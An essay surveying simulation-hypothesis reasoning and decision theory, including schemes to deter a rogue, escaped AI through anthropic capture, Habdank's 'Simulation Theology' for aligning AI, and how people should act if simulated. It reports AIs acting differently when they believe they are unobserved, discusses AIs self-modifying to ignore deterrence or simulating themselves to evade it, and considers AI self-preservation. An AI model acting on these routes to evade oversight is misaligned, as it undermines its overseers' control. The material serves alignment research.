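*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to predictors that belong to the world they predict. In this theory, each hypothesis is a universe containing both the agent and its surroundings. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and an action it is considering can be evidence about which universe it lives in.

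The main difficulty is that a universe containing such an agent also contains the agent's predictions, which depend on all the universes it considers possible. Meulemans and colleagues address this with a *reflective universal inductor*, a hypothetical device that answers whether the probability that the next bit is a 1 is greater than p. It calculates this probability by averaging over programs that can themselves use the device. The researchers prove that a consistent set of answers exists. The agent's hypotheses then include its own universe, so its predictions converge on the truth, even when other agents in that universe are predicting it.

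This closes much of the gap Wentworth noticed in the guarantee, but it doesn't answer Christiano. Convergence is a long-run result, and inhabitants who wait for one decisive forecast can do their damage before the predictor converges. The theory also weakens nostalgebraist's objection within its own setting, because inhabitants of these universes can consult the device to learn what a predictor expects. They can ask it only a limited number of questions for each action, and everyone who uses it must have the same prior. No real computer could provide such a device, so his doubts about practical predictors remain.

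An embedded agent can also get stuck with a false belief, as AIXI can with a bad choice of language. It may take any departure from its usual behaviour as evidence that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards, and so never test the belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such beliefs exist for every deterministic way of behaving in every environment. They suspect that embedding could make this problem worse, because an embedded agent, unlike ordinary AIXI, treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it is in.

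Their agents are embedded in a different sense from Kosoy's. Each of their universes is a program that prints the agent's sequence of actions and observations. The honest program still has to locate that agent in its universe, and simulators can still provide a shorter way to print the same sequence.

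## Can simulators influence an agent by making it suspect it is simulated?

Simulators can also try to influence agents that don't use the universal prior. They run copies of an agent facing an important decision, with the same memories and evidence as the original, and reward the copies that choose what the simulators want. A base-level agent that expects this can't tell whether it is one of the copies. If the reward is large enough, it makes the rewarded choice, even though nobody at the base level will ever reward it. This lets the simulators influence a world they may have no way to reach.

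### From Nelson's promise to anthropic capture

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using this suspicion as a last defence against a rogue AI, one that has escaped human control and pursues its own aims. His example, posted on the SL4 mailing list, was an AI about to turn the whole Earth into computers to carry out a calculation to 400 decimal places. Nelson would promise publicly that if people built a friendly AI instead, he would later ask the friendly AI to simulate the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations. If this copy tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished the calculation. If it rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the promise on the internet would have to consider that it might be the copy.

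Nobody knows what would best persuade such an AI, so Nelson also promised to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then to act as if he had made that one.

Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying, given what was at stake. In two blog posts, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) and one from earlier that month, he listed ways it could go wrong. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its makers might build it to believe that its world is real. Nelson called such an AI irrational in one sense, because AIs in its position would on average achieve more of their goals if they took seriously the possibility that they were simulated. He also suspected that Elga, who had argued that Dr. Evil should surrender, would not surrender in that situation.

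Bostrom called this influence *anthropic capture* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) summarises Bostrom's example, in which an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals thinks it may well be simulated and so behaves in ways it expects its simulators to reward. Modest goals make the AI easier to influence because it gives up little by complying. Nelson's AI can probably finish its calculation without using the Earth if it is real, but it loses everything it wants if it is a copy and refuses to comply.

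An AI could also use this method. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of another chapter of Bostrom's book, lists blackmail and making outside agents unsure where they are among the reasons an AI might simulate minds. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* develops Nelson's idea by telling the AI that it is probably in a test of its benevolence with an unknown number of levels. An AI that escaped one simulation would still not know whether it had reached the base level.

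### How many copies, and how large a reward?

Let p be the agent's credence that it is a copy, R the reward a copy gets for complying, and C what complying costs the agent at the base level. Complying is better when

p × R > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that people build a friendly AI and run copies of the rogue AI, and an 80% chance that the rogue AI is real and nobody runs any copies. The simulators want the rogue AI to spare the Earth, which would leave the real one with one less planet. The rogue AI values every planet equally, and SSA's reference class contains only observers with the same evidence as the rogue AI.

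| Copies | Credence in being a copy, SSA | Planets each copy must get, SSA | Credence in being a copy, SIA | Planets each copy must get, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | More than 4 | 20% | More than 4 |
| 100 | 20% | More than 4 | 96% | More than 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | More than 4 | 99.9996% | More than 0.000004 |

Under SSA, simulators gain nothing by running more than one copy. Under SIA, a million copies would each accept a tiny part of a planet, but the simulators would still have to give them more than four planets in total. An updateless agent requires the same total without asking whether it is a copy, because it weighs a 20% chance of getting that total against an 80% chance of losing a planet.

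Simulators therefore can't get an agent to comply for a small reward just by running more copies. At these odds, they have to give more than four planets to save one, and more than two universes to get half of one. A smaller reward is enough only if the agent cares little about what it gives up.

### An oracle that advises surrender

To influence an agent that only wants to make accurate forecasts, simulators don't need to offer it a reward. David Matolcsi gives an example in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe after each possible decision. When neighbouring aliens demand territory, people ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they fight, and if they give in. Humanity would win the war by any ordinary calculation. The demands are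 unjust, and meeting them would hurt humanity.

But the oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation. A short simulation that contains only an oracle and its observations takes little compute, so simulators could run millions of them for every real crisis. They might do this to influence real oracles. The oracle also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values are, so most simulators would probably favour the aliens. Those simulators would show the oracle a satisfied president after a surrender and a dissatisfied one after a war. The oracle therefore predicts that surrender is more likely than war to win the president's approval.

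A small majority of simulators is enough to change the oracle's advice. Suppose the oracle is 99.9% confident that it is simulated, and 60% of the simulations favour the aliens while 40% favour the humans. Then it predicts about a 60% chance of approval after surrender and 40% after war, even if a real president would almost certainly prefer war.

Matolcsi identifies two errors in this arrangement. One is that the oracle's odds of being simulated differ from those of the people it advises. A farmer whose planet the aliens take over asks why anyone would simulate his life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would make little sense, but it thinks the simulators produced only the one sentence it heard him say.

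Suppose there is one real crisis, one detailed simulation of everybody involved, and 1,000 simulations of the oracle alone. If each gives equal weight to every copy of itself, the oracle should be 99.9% confident that it is simulated, and the farmer only 50%. Both may be reasoning correctly. The people go wrong when they treat the oracle's forecast as a forecast of their own future.

Making the oracle assume that everyone around it exists would remove this difference, but Matolcsi thinks simulators could still influence it. The resources needed to simulate the whole Earth might be worth little compared with a decision that affects an entire universe. He thinks the more important error was that people asked for probabilities without weighting them by the stakes in each case.

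### Could people make the promise now?

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi proposes that people use the method themselves. If humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, one that shares human aims, and then settles much of the universe, humanity should spend a small part of its resources simulating civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. If an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators would watch what it does.

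To get the reward, the AI must stop other dangerous AIs, leave humans unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is simulated. The simulators then give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harms humans, or investigates the simulation first, gets at most a computer to run on. An AI that makes the change but is not simulated can still take the rest of the universe.

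Matolcsi proposes offering more to an AI that cares mainly about its own survival. The simulators guarantee its survival if it hands power to an AI that shares human aims, give it a 50% chance if it only spares the humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it does neither. Suppose such an AI is 20% confident that it is simulated, and that sparing the Earth would lower its chance of surviving at the base level by 0.1 percentage points. Sparing the Earth would then raise its overall chance of survival by about 4.9 points.

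Despite the title of his piece, Matolcsi says the plan involves no trick, because people in luckier worlds would really give something up for those in unluckier ones. He concedes that someone who simply adds up the good across all worlds should reject a deal that gives up ten planets to save one. He supports the plan because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

### Who would pay?

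Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, argued earlier that decision theory wouldn't save people from an AI that didn't care about them. He doubts that the survivors would have enough resources for Matolcsi's plan. He also thinks that being 20% confident of success doesn't mean people succeed in 20% of the worlds that branch off from the present, because the outcome may already be nearly settled even though we don't know what it is.

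If people succeed in one world in ten, the survivors must give up more than nine planets for each planet they save. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, they must give up about 4 × 10²² stars for each star they save, which Soares estimates is about all the stars they could reach. Matolcsi replies that what matters is the chance of success across civilisations roughly like ours, including ones that separated from our history long ago. Soares agrees that such civilisations may do better, but says they would also have many more failed worlds to rescue and less reason to care about ours. He adds that other AIs might offer our AI a better deal.

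The AI could also lose more than a planet by sparing people. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay in settling the universe puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. If sparing people delayed the AI by a year, and people succeeded in one world in ten, the survivors would have to give the AI more than 27 galaxies in return. That is still less than two billionths of the galaxies they could reach, so a delay of this size wouldn't make the plan infeasible, and it matters much less than the odds of success.

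### Would anyone keep the promise?

One commenter on Matolcsi's post objected that nothing we do today can bind the people who would have to give up the resources. A child might vow to spend a fortune on comic books and action figures, then grow up to be rich and ignore the vow. Matolcsi answered that the adult might well keep a solemn promise to spend one hundred-millionth of the fortune on action figures. The commenter replied that this would be a bigger sacrifice for people who could use all their resources for what they ultimately value than for a rich person who is running out of things to buy.

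The AI doesn't have to be certain that people will keep the promise. Suppose they would simulate one AI in each successful world and pay it ten planets. If they succeed half the time, sparing the Earth is worthwhile for an AI that averages over all these worlds if the chance that they keep the promise exceeds 10%. If they succeed one time in ten, the chance must exceed 90%, though a larger payment would lower this threshold. Doubts about the promise therefore matter most when people are unlikely to succeed, which is also when they most need the plan.

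### Could the AI tell?

Matolcsi expects the simulators to be far more advanced than the young AI they have to deceive. They could interfere with its senses or even its reasoning. If no computer simulation were convincing enough, they could let life evolve on a real planet under a sky of fake stars. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes a more extreme case in which simulators remove evidence of the outside world from mathematics and logic themselves, though it's unclear what that would involve.

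Soares objected that the survivors won't know exactly which AIs took over elsewhere, so they will simulate plausible ones, nearly all of which may exist nowhere else. Matolcsi answered by imagining two very different AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One is simulated and will get ten real planets for giving up a simulated one, while the other is real and would lose a planet. If neither can tell which it is, each gains 4.5 planets on average by agreeing to give up a planet. The simulators can therefore use an inexact copy, as long as it can't tell that it is simulated.

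While negotiating a bet about this, Soares conceded that his objection about exact copies had been wrong. But he still thinks that a superintelligence would be hard to fool and that the simulations are unnecessary, because aliens who wanted to save us could openly pay the AI for us. He expects such buyers to have purposes of their own, so the result could be strange rather than nice.

An AI could also respond with simulations of its own. Nelson had worried that a rogue AI following evidential decision theory might create many copies of itself. If the AI will later simulate its own early life and let every copy succeed, its younger self has reason to think it is one of those copies and can safely ignore the humans. Suppose humans win 1% of the time and then run a million simulations, while the AI wins the other 99% of the time. Under SIA, the AI needs to run only about a million simulations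 when it wins for its younger self to be 99% confident that it isn't in one of the humans' simulations.

Matolcsi replies that the AI would also have to offer the copies more than people do, since the copies care about what they get and not just about how many of them there are. This argument works against an AI that wants as many planets as possible. He is less sure about one that wants only to survive, because guaranteeing the survival of all its copies might take very few resources.

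### A worldview instead of a promise

Habdank proposes giving an AI a set of beliefs called Simulation Theology. In this worldview, an optimiser at the base level runs our universe to produce training data, much as engineers train a robot's control program on thousands of simulated robots. The optimiser uses data from human lives to improve a model of human intelligence. The AI's own behaviour doesn't contribute, so the AI can't take humanity's place. If the AI controlled people's choices or made their lives alike, the data would be poor.

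An AI that believed this would have three reasons to protect people. Humanity would be the purpose of its world. The optimiser would have no reason to continue a simulation without useful human data, so the AI's survival would depend on ours. The optimiser would also see everything, so the AI could never expect to get away with causing harm. Habdank thinks these reasons would work better together than separately. For example, an AI that cared about its survival but didn't believe anyone was watching might risk one violation in the hope that it would go unnoticed.

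Habdank cites experiments in which AI models behaved better when they thought someone was testing them. In stress tests of 16 models, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that the situation was a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. This is evidence that beliefs about being watched affect behaviour. But those models suspected that AI researchers were testing them, which is a much more ordinary belief than that the universe exists to train humans.

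Habdank's position paper proposes experiments to test whether the three reasons work better together, but reports no results from them. It acknowledges that the most dangerous systems might be the least receptive to the worldview, or might only pretend to accept it. Another difficulty is that Habdank chose the worldview's claims because they would make an AI behave well, presents them as a hypothesis rather than as facts, and wants the whole worldview to be public. An AI that read the paper would learn why people wanted it to believe in the optimiser, but would get no evidence that the optimiser exists. By contrast, Nelson's and Matolcsi's promises are at least some evidence that people would run the simulations they describe.

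### Simulators who want different things

Simulators with opposed aims can cancel each other's influence, just as the possibility of an anti-Newcomb predictor can cancel that of a Newcomb predictor. Suppose an AI is equally confident that friendly simulators will give it ten planets for sparing the Earth and that hostile simulators will give it ten for destroying the Earth. Its decision then depends only on what it would lose by sparing the Earth at the base level.

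Simulators who reward neither choice don't give an agent a reason to prefer either one, however many simulations they run. The forum post *Our Reality* suggests that an AI spreading through space runs our universe to learn what rival AIs it might meet. Such a simulator would want to see what a young AI does, but would have no reason to reward it for kindness.

Matolcsi thinks the most likely simulators of our era are the descendants of a civilisation like ours, or AIs that replaced one. He argues that human-friendly descendants have at least as much reason to run such simulations as the AIs do. But his oracle concludes the opposite about human interests, because it considers simulators from many kinds of civilisation and expects most of them to prefer the aliens. We have no evidence about which view is right, and an AI's decision could depend on it.

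Rival simulators might also cooperate. In the oracle story, they would all benefit if people handed power to an AI that estimates what the various simulators want and serves those aims. They could reward that choice even if they disagreed about everything else.

### Refusing to give in

An agent can also adopt a policy of ignoring threats. Suppose simulators plan to torture every copy that refuses to obey them. If they can predict that the agent will refuse anyway, the torture gains them nothing, so they have no reason to run the copies. The agent then avoids the torture without having to obey. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests that people who study which simulators are likely to exist would have to commit in advance not to give in to their blackmail.

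This policy shouldn't cover every offer. Kosoy describes a threat as an attempt to change someone's incentives that they would have been better off committing in advance to ignore. An agent that ignored Matolcsi's offer of ten planets would lose a profitable trade. Matolcsi tries to keep his proposal from becoming a threat by making sure that even an uncooperative AI is glad to have existed.

Soares thinks some AIs would treat Matolcsi's offer as a threat anyway. An AI that cares about the average experience of all its copies may prefer to have no copies in Matolcsi's simulations, since all its experience would then be in a universe it controls. Whether an offer is a threat can therefore depend on what the agent values. The optimiser in Simulation Theology isn't making a threat in Kosoy's sense, because it would end a useless simulation whether or not the AI responded to the prospect of being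 shut down.

A policy of refusal works only against simulators who can predict it and have no other reason to carry out their threats. The agent also has to adopt the policy early, because a causal decision theorist who first considers refusing after learning of the threat may expect a better result from giving in. A critic of Nelson's plan pointed out that a rogue AI could change itself to ignore such threats before it looked at the outside world. An accurate copy of the AI would do the same, so Nelson's promise would have no effect on either one.

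Nelson recognised that his plan would fail against an AI whose goals concern only things outside any simulation, because such an AI doesn't care what happens to the simulated Earth or whether a simulated calculation finishes. Matolcsi would instead offer the AI real planets, which could matter to an AI that wants paperclips at the base level. To resist this offer too, the AI would have to care only about what it can bring about if it is not simulated, or refuse to consider that it might be.

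One commenter on *Our Reality* argues that an agent should ask how likely each possible world is, without asking which of its copies it is. Because all the copies in a world shape it together, having more of them shouldn't give that world more weight. On this view, simulators can't gain influence just by running more copies, but they can by offering the agent enough in return.

### Can decision theory correct bad beliefs?

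An agent might overestimate how likely such simulators are to exist. Suppose there is a 1% chance that simulators run one copy of the agent and reward it with two planets for giving up one, but the agent's prior is 50%. In the remaining cases, the agent is at the base level and would lose a planet. Accepting would lose the agent 0.97 planets on average, but because of its mistaken prior, it expects to gain half a planet.

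A causal decision theorist makes this mistake because it is too confident that it is the copy. An updateless agent compares policies using the same prior, so it also accepts. A different decision theory can stop an agent from giving in to threats or being influenced by the number of copies, but it can't correct the 50% probability.

Experience may not correct the agent in time either. If the simulation is good enough, everything the agent sees before deciding is as likely at the base level as in the simulation. It gets evidence only when the promised planets fail to arrive, and by then it may have given up its own planet for good. The agent can believe a false threat even longer, because it never tests the threat if it always obeys.

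Simulators could also influence an AI that is still learning its values by observing people. They could show it people who behave as if they wanted whatever the simulators want. Telling the AI to act as if it were at the base level would help only if it could distinguish between what it learned from real people and what simulators might have shown it.

Kosoy suggests it might be possible to give an AI an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, though she thinks this could be very difficult in practice. Someone would have to specify which hypotheses count as simulations. The AI would also ignore real simulators, even with excellent evidence that they existed and would keep their promises.

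## What should someone do who may be simulated?

Most people who wonder whether they are simulated have received no offer from simulators and don't know who might be watching. Writers disagree about how these people should live. Some recommend enjoying the present, or helping others now instead of trying to shape the distant future. Others think nothing should change.

### Hanson's advice

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson starts from the ordinary rule that decisions should account for every world one might live in, weighted by its probability. A small chance of being simulated should therefore slightly influence any choice whose consequences would differ in a simulation. He assumes people have ordinary desires, such as to live long and be well thought of. He uses people's reasons for running simulations today to guess what simulators want, and suspects that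 most simulations of history will be for entertainment.

His example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one night so that a guest from the future can attend. The program includes the people in the building and perhaps a few others visible from it. If the guest wanders into the city, the simulators may erase the other partygoers and create people on the street instead. A simulated partygoer who wants to live longer should therefore keep the guest there and make sure nobody is bored. She has little reason to save for retirement or to help the poor in Ethiopia, because she will never retire and the simulation does not include Ethiopia.

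Nobody knows which simulation, if any, they are in. But Hanson thinks the possibility of being simulated still supports some general advice, as long as the same choices make sense in most of the simulations a person might be in.

| Hanson's advice | What it assumes about typical simulations |
|---|---|
| Live more for today | They end long before human history would |
| Care less about distant people | Many of those people are crude imitations |
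| Be entertaining, and keep famous people interested in you | Simulators watch for fun or play famous people themselves, and stop when they get bored |
| Take part in pivotal events | Simulators are most interested in turning points |
| Make the world look likely to become rich | Simulators prefer worlds that resemble their own past |
| Live a praiseworthy life | Simulators reward and punish |

If every simulation reproduced all of human history, including the future, only people who want to influence the base level or impress someone there would have a reason to act differently.

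The advice to care less about distant people needs an especially strong assumption, that simulations of very few people are extremely common. Bostrom calculates that most simulated people would live in single-mind simulations only if these outnumbered ancestor-simulations by about 100 billion to one. Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) adds that simulators who run huge numbers of copies of *you* alone are probably much rarer than simulators who run many different people. Hanson himself later told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he doubts he is simulated, because people in the future probably won't be that interested in us, just as we spend very little time simulating typical farmers or foragers.

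Bostrom thinks Hanson's points may be sound but are weak, and that other considerations partly counterbalance them. He advises people who may be simulated to brush their teeth, get enough sleep, and be kind to other people and animals.

*Algorithmic Idealism III* (2025) calls the simulation hypothesis irrelevant to an agent that only wants to maximise the rewards it observes, because simulated and unsimulated worlds look the same to it. But the hypothesis is irrelevant only if the two kinds of world will continue to look the same. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its simulation will end next year, it should collect its rewards sooner.

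### Acting as if at the base level

A person can believe that she is probably simulated and still have good reason to act as if she weren't. Suppose a woman is 99.9% confident that she is in a simulation that will end soon. She can spend her spare time helping her neighbours or working to prevent human extinction. If she is in the simulation, helping her neighbours does 1 unit of good and working against extinction does none. If she isn't simulated, working against extinction does an expected 1,000,000 units of good, because the whole future of humanity may depend on it.

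- Simulation: 0.999 × 1 = 0.999
- Base level: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

Working against extinction is better by about a thousand to one, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. As a comparison, Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar, who says that a person who thinks he is Napoleon should still act like Napoleon, even if he knows that everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution. If that person is right, his actions matter a great deal.

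Matolcsi makes the argument in terms of bets. He believes he is probably in a tiny simulation whenever he writes about simulations. Few people think about the subject, but simulators might be curious about it and rerun many times the moments when someone does. He therefore thinks there is a decent chance that, when he finishes writing, the simulators will thank him for his work with a message in the sky and then switch him off.

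He still wouldn't bet $100 that the message will appear. Suppose he is 90% confident of seeing it and a friend offers him even odds. He would have no time to spend his winnings, but he would have a 10% chance of losing $100 that he could have used, so the bet costs him $10 on average. He makes his other decisions the same way, so he behaves fairly normally despite his strange forecasts.

Matolcsi's argument assumes that more depends on choices made at the base level than on choices made in simulations. He allows that some simulations may be very large, or may offer their inhabitants rewards in the world outside, but he expects unsimulated civilisations to control much more in total.

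### Adding up the copies

The calculation for the woman treats her as one person in one place. But if some simulations contain copies of her who deliberate exactly as she does, they will all make the same choice. If she helps her neighbours, all her copies help theirs, and Tomasik argues that she should count the good they all do.

This doesn't always change the answer, because her credence may already reflect the number of copies. If she is 99.9% confident of being simulated because she knows she has exactly 999 simulated copies, helping the neighbours does 999 units of good in the simulations. Working against extinction does 1,000,000 units at the base level, so it is still better by about a thousand to one.

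The answer can reverse if she is unsure whether simulations exist. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.1% chance that she has no copies and a 99.9% chance that she has a billion. If the reference class contains only her and her copies, SSA again makes her about 99.9% confident that she is simulated. The table shows the expected good from each choice, counting only what helping the neighbours achieves in simulations.

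| What she believes | Method | Helping neighbours | Working against extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has 999 copies | As one person | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| She has 999 copies | Summed over copies | 999 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% no copies, 99.9% a billion | As one person | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% no copies, 99.9% a billion | Summed over copies | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, helping the neighbours is about a thousand times better. This undermines the argument that everyone should act as if they were at the base level because nobody can be certain of being simulated. A small chance that there are no simulations keeps the woman's credence that she is at the base level at 0.1% or higher, but it doesn't cancel the good that a billion copies would do if they exist.

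For this to work, the copies have to decide the same way she does. If only one in a million did, she would be choosing for about 1,000 copies, and working against extinction would again be better.

### How much less does the far future matter?

Tomasik applies this reasoning to charity. One of his examples of helping now is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects are born to suffer. His example of shaping the far future is spreading the view that people shouldn't run detailed simulations of ecosystems, because the simulations would contain suffering.

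Let E be the amount of experience on Earth in the near term, and N the much larger amount in the future of an average civilisation. Let F be the share of that future experience that belongs to simulated planets on the verge of colonising space, as ours may be. There are then F × N / E simulated planets for every real one. Helping now affects E on each planet, which adds up to F × N in the simulations and E on the real planet. Work aimed at the far future affects N, but only from the real planet. Tomasik multiplies this by T, for how much more intense and controllable future experiences may be, and by D, a discount for how hard it is to influence them. The value of shaping the far future divided by the value of helping now is

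(N × T × D) / (F × N + E) = T × D / (F + E/N).

His rough guesses are 10⁴ for T, 10⁻³ for D and 10⁻⁶ for F. The discount, D, reflects how hard it is to tell which actions will help in the long run, and the chance that later generations will undo them. If E/N is 10⁻³⁰, shaping the far future is 10³¹ times as valuable as helping now if there are no such simulations, but only 10⁷ times as valuable with his guess for F.

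So simulations greatly reduce the advantage of shaping the far future, but on these numbers that work is still ten million times as valuable as helping now. A larger future would hardly increase the ratio, because it would also contain more simulations. With other guesses, such as an F of 10% and a T of 10, helping now is ten times as valuable as shaping the far future. Tomasik concludes that the question needs more research and favours a mix of both kinds of work.

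If we are in a simulation, the benefits of helping now could also be offset elsewhere. If people reduced wildlife by 10%, the simulators might use the saved computing power to run 10% more Earths, leaving total animal suffering almost unchanged. Tomasik thinks this is a serious worry, but he notes that simulators may not want more Earths and that much of the computation may go to weather, soil and oceans rather than animals.

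### Deciding without a credence

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks what identical copies should do, and he doesn't first ask how likely each is to be in a particular place. In one of his examples, a version of Sleeping Beauty, a machine creates one woman if a fair coin lands heads and two identical women, in separate, identical rooms, if it lands tails. Each woman can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends on how she values what happens to her copy.

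Suppose she wants the *total* gain to be as large as possible. At a price of x pounds, heads loses x and tails gains 1 − x twice. The expected total is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy for anything less than £2/3. If she cares about the *average* gain per woman, tails counts only once. The expected average is ½ − x, and she should pay at most £1/2. These are the prices that SIA and SSA would suggest to someone who considered only her own bet, but Armstrong derives them from what she values and the ordinary probability of the coin toss.

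The same difference matters for the woman who may have a billion copies. If she cares about the average good done per copy, helping her neighbours is worth 1 unit. Working against extinction is worth 1,000,000 units if she has no copies and about a thousandth of a unit if she has a billion, so its expected value is about 1,000 units. That makes working against extinction better again. The reversal in the table therefore depends on adding up the good instead of averaging it.

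Agents who follow Armstrong's theory look for what he calls *self-confirming linkings*. A linking restricts which combinations of choices two agents can make, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when both believe it. For identical agents, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming. If they both believed "We will choose differently", they would still reason in the same way and choose alike, so that linking is not self-confirming.

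Armstrong describes his theory as the version of updateless decision theory for problems about self-location. Updateless choice already covers all of an agent's copies, so it doesn't need an extra rule to include them. A contributor to the forum discussion *Are we so good to simulate* says that working out where you are and acting accordingly only approximates choosing the policy that produces the multiverse you want.

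When a causal decision theorist weighs a choice, she doesn't count what her copies do, because she doesn't cause it. But if she uses SIA, she starts by giving much more weight to the world with a billion copies, so she also ends up helping her neighbours. Armstrong notes that causal decision theory with SIA generally leads to the same choices as evidential decision theory with SSA.

### What if I care only about myself?

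Selfish copies can be identical and still want different things. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both say "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. A selfish woman gains nothing when her copy profits from a coupon, so she has no reason to add their profits together.

Even if she is selfish, what she should pay for the coupon also depends on whom she counts as herself. Suppose the machine can create two women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and heads creates one of them at random. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about her own body, heads costs her money only in the quarter of cases where the coin lands heads and she is the one created. Her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ¼x, so she should pay up to £2/3. If she regards whichever woman exists on heads as herself, heads costs her money half the time, and she should pay at most £1/2. Matolcsi suspects that caring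 about "this me" but not one's other copies is incoherent. He finds it more coherent to care about others in proportion to how similar they are to oneself.

The argument from stakes is also much weaker for selfish people, because an ordinary person's own life is not a million times more valuable at the base level. Suppose someone can spend $100 on dinner tonight, or save it and get twice as much enjoyment from it in thirty years. If she is 60% confident that she is in a simulation that will end before then, saving is worth only 40% × 2, or 0.8 dinners, so she should go out to dinner, as Hanson's advice suggests.

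Neal's selfish chooser in Newcomb's problem can ignore the possibility of being a copy, but the diner has to consider it, because a simulated person can enjoy dinner too.

The forum post *Is Our Universe A Newcomb’s Paradox Simulation?* suggests that our choice between pursuing pleasure and working for the far future is evidence about whether we are simulated. If people like us work for the far future, our civilisation may survive and run many simulations, so we are probably in one. If we all choose pleasure, those simulations never exist. One reply points out that AIs or aliens might simulate us anyway.

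### Could we end our own simulation?

Greene uses similar reasoning to argue that running ancestor simulations could be fatal. If every simulated civilisation ran simulations of its own, the base-level computer would soon run out of capacity. Programmers today usually stop a program that behaves like this, and simulators might do the same. They could instead change the simulated people or their laws of physics so that nobody built computers capable of running such simulations, but this might make the simulation useless for research.

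His example is Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will simulate millions of versions of her past. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. The others continue for her natural lifespan. She values running the program at +1 if she is at the base level and −1 if she is simulated, and she values not running it at 0.

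Suppose the program creates a million simulated Margarets who face the same decision as the original and reason the same way. If she decides to run it, the original probably does too, and the simulations then exist, so the chance that she is the original is about one in a million. The expected value of running the program is then almost −1, so according to evidential decision theory she should not run it.

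Causal decision theory gives no stable answer. The more confident she is that she will run the program, the more likely she is to be simulated and to die if she runs it. But the more confident she is that she won't, the more likely she is to be at the base level and able to run it safely. Greene thinks she should refuse. If she expects to refuse for reasons the original would share, she should also believe that she is not simulated.

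For an updateless Margaret, refusing may not save anyone, because the simulated Margarets never exist if the original refuses. If she cares only about the original, she should run the program. If she cares about all of them, the right choice depends on whether a life that ends at the moment of decision is worse than no life.

Even without evidential reasoning, a civilisation faces some risk from starting its own simulations. Suppose people are 20% confident that they are simulated and think that, if they are, there is a 10% chance their simulators would respond to nested simulations by ending the world. On causal reasoning, starting such simulations has a 2% chance of killing everyone. On evidential reasoning, the risk is closer to 10% if the decision to start them is strong evidence of being simulated. Greene says that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near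 Geneva, would have needed extreme benefits to justify even a 0.001% chance of catastrophe.

### The risk of finding out

Greene also thinks it could be dangerous to test whether we are simulated, for instance by looking for signs of a grid in cosmic rays. He compares this to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded, where you learn little if you survive. Researchers who simulate history want to know how an unsimulated civilisation would have developed. If simulated people discover what they are and change their behaviour, the simulation may no longer be useful, and the researchers may stop it.

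This argument doesn't depend on evidential reasoning, because the test would *cause* the discovery. Suppose there is a 20% chance that we are simulated, a 1% chance that the test would detect the simulation if so, and a 10% chance that the simulators would then end it. The risk that the test leads them to end the simulation is 0.02%, which is 20 times the 0.001% in the accelerator example.

Bostrom agrees that it would probably be wiser not to run a test that clearly showed whether we are simulated, but he thinks such a test would be hard to design because simulators could fake the results. He sees no similar danger in philosophical arguments about simulation, since people who aren't simulated would make the same arguments.

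Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, recommend performing such a test if anyone invents one. They offer several replies to Greene, each meant to work even if the earlier ones fail:

- Simulators may be just as interested in simulated worlds as in unsimulated ones, especially if they suspect that they are simulated themselves.
- The discovery may change little. People would still have to deal with wars and climate change, and many already believe that someone created the world.
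- Even if it changed history, people at the base level could *mistakenly* conclude that they were simulated, so researchers could still learn what such a belief does.
- Caution doesn't clearly favour avoiding the test, because simulators might also end simulations whose inhabitants fail to make the discovery.

The point about mistaken discoveries is a direct reply to Greene's claim that the data would become useless. The appeal to caution is weaker because it works only if the two dangers are about equally likely. If one in 1,000 simulators would stop a simulation after a discovery and one in 10,000 would stop it for lack of one, not looking is still safer, though nobody has evidence for either number.

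### Simulators with unknown purposes

Pleasing simulators is difficult without knowing what they want. Habdank observes that believing one is simulated doesn't by itself make a person kinder, because the implications depend on what the simulation is for. Simulators who want entertainment might enjoy violence, those who reward virtue would not, and historians might prefer that everyone behave normally.

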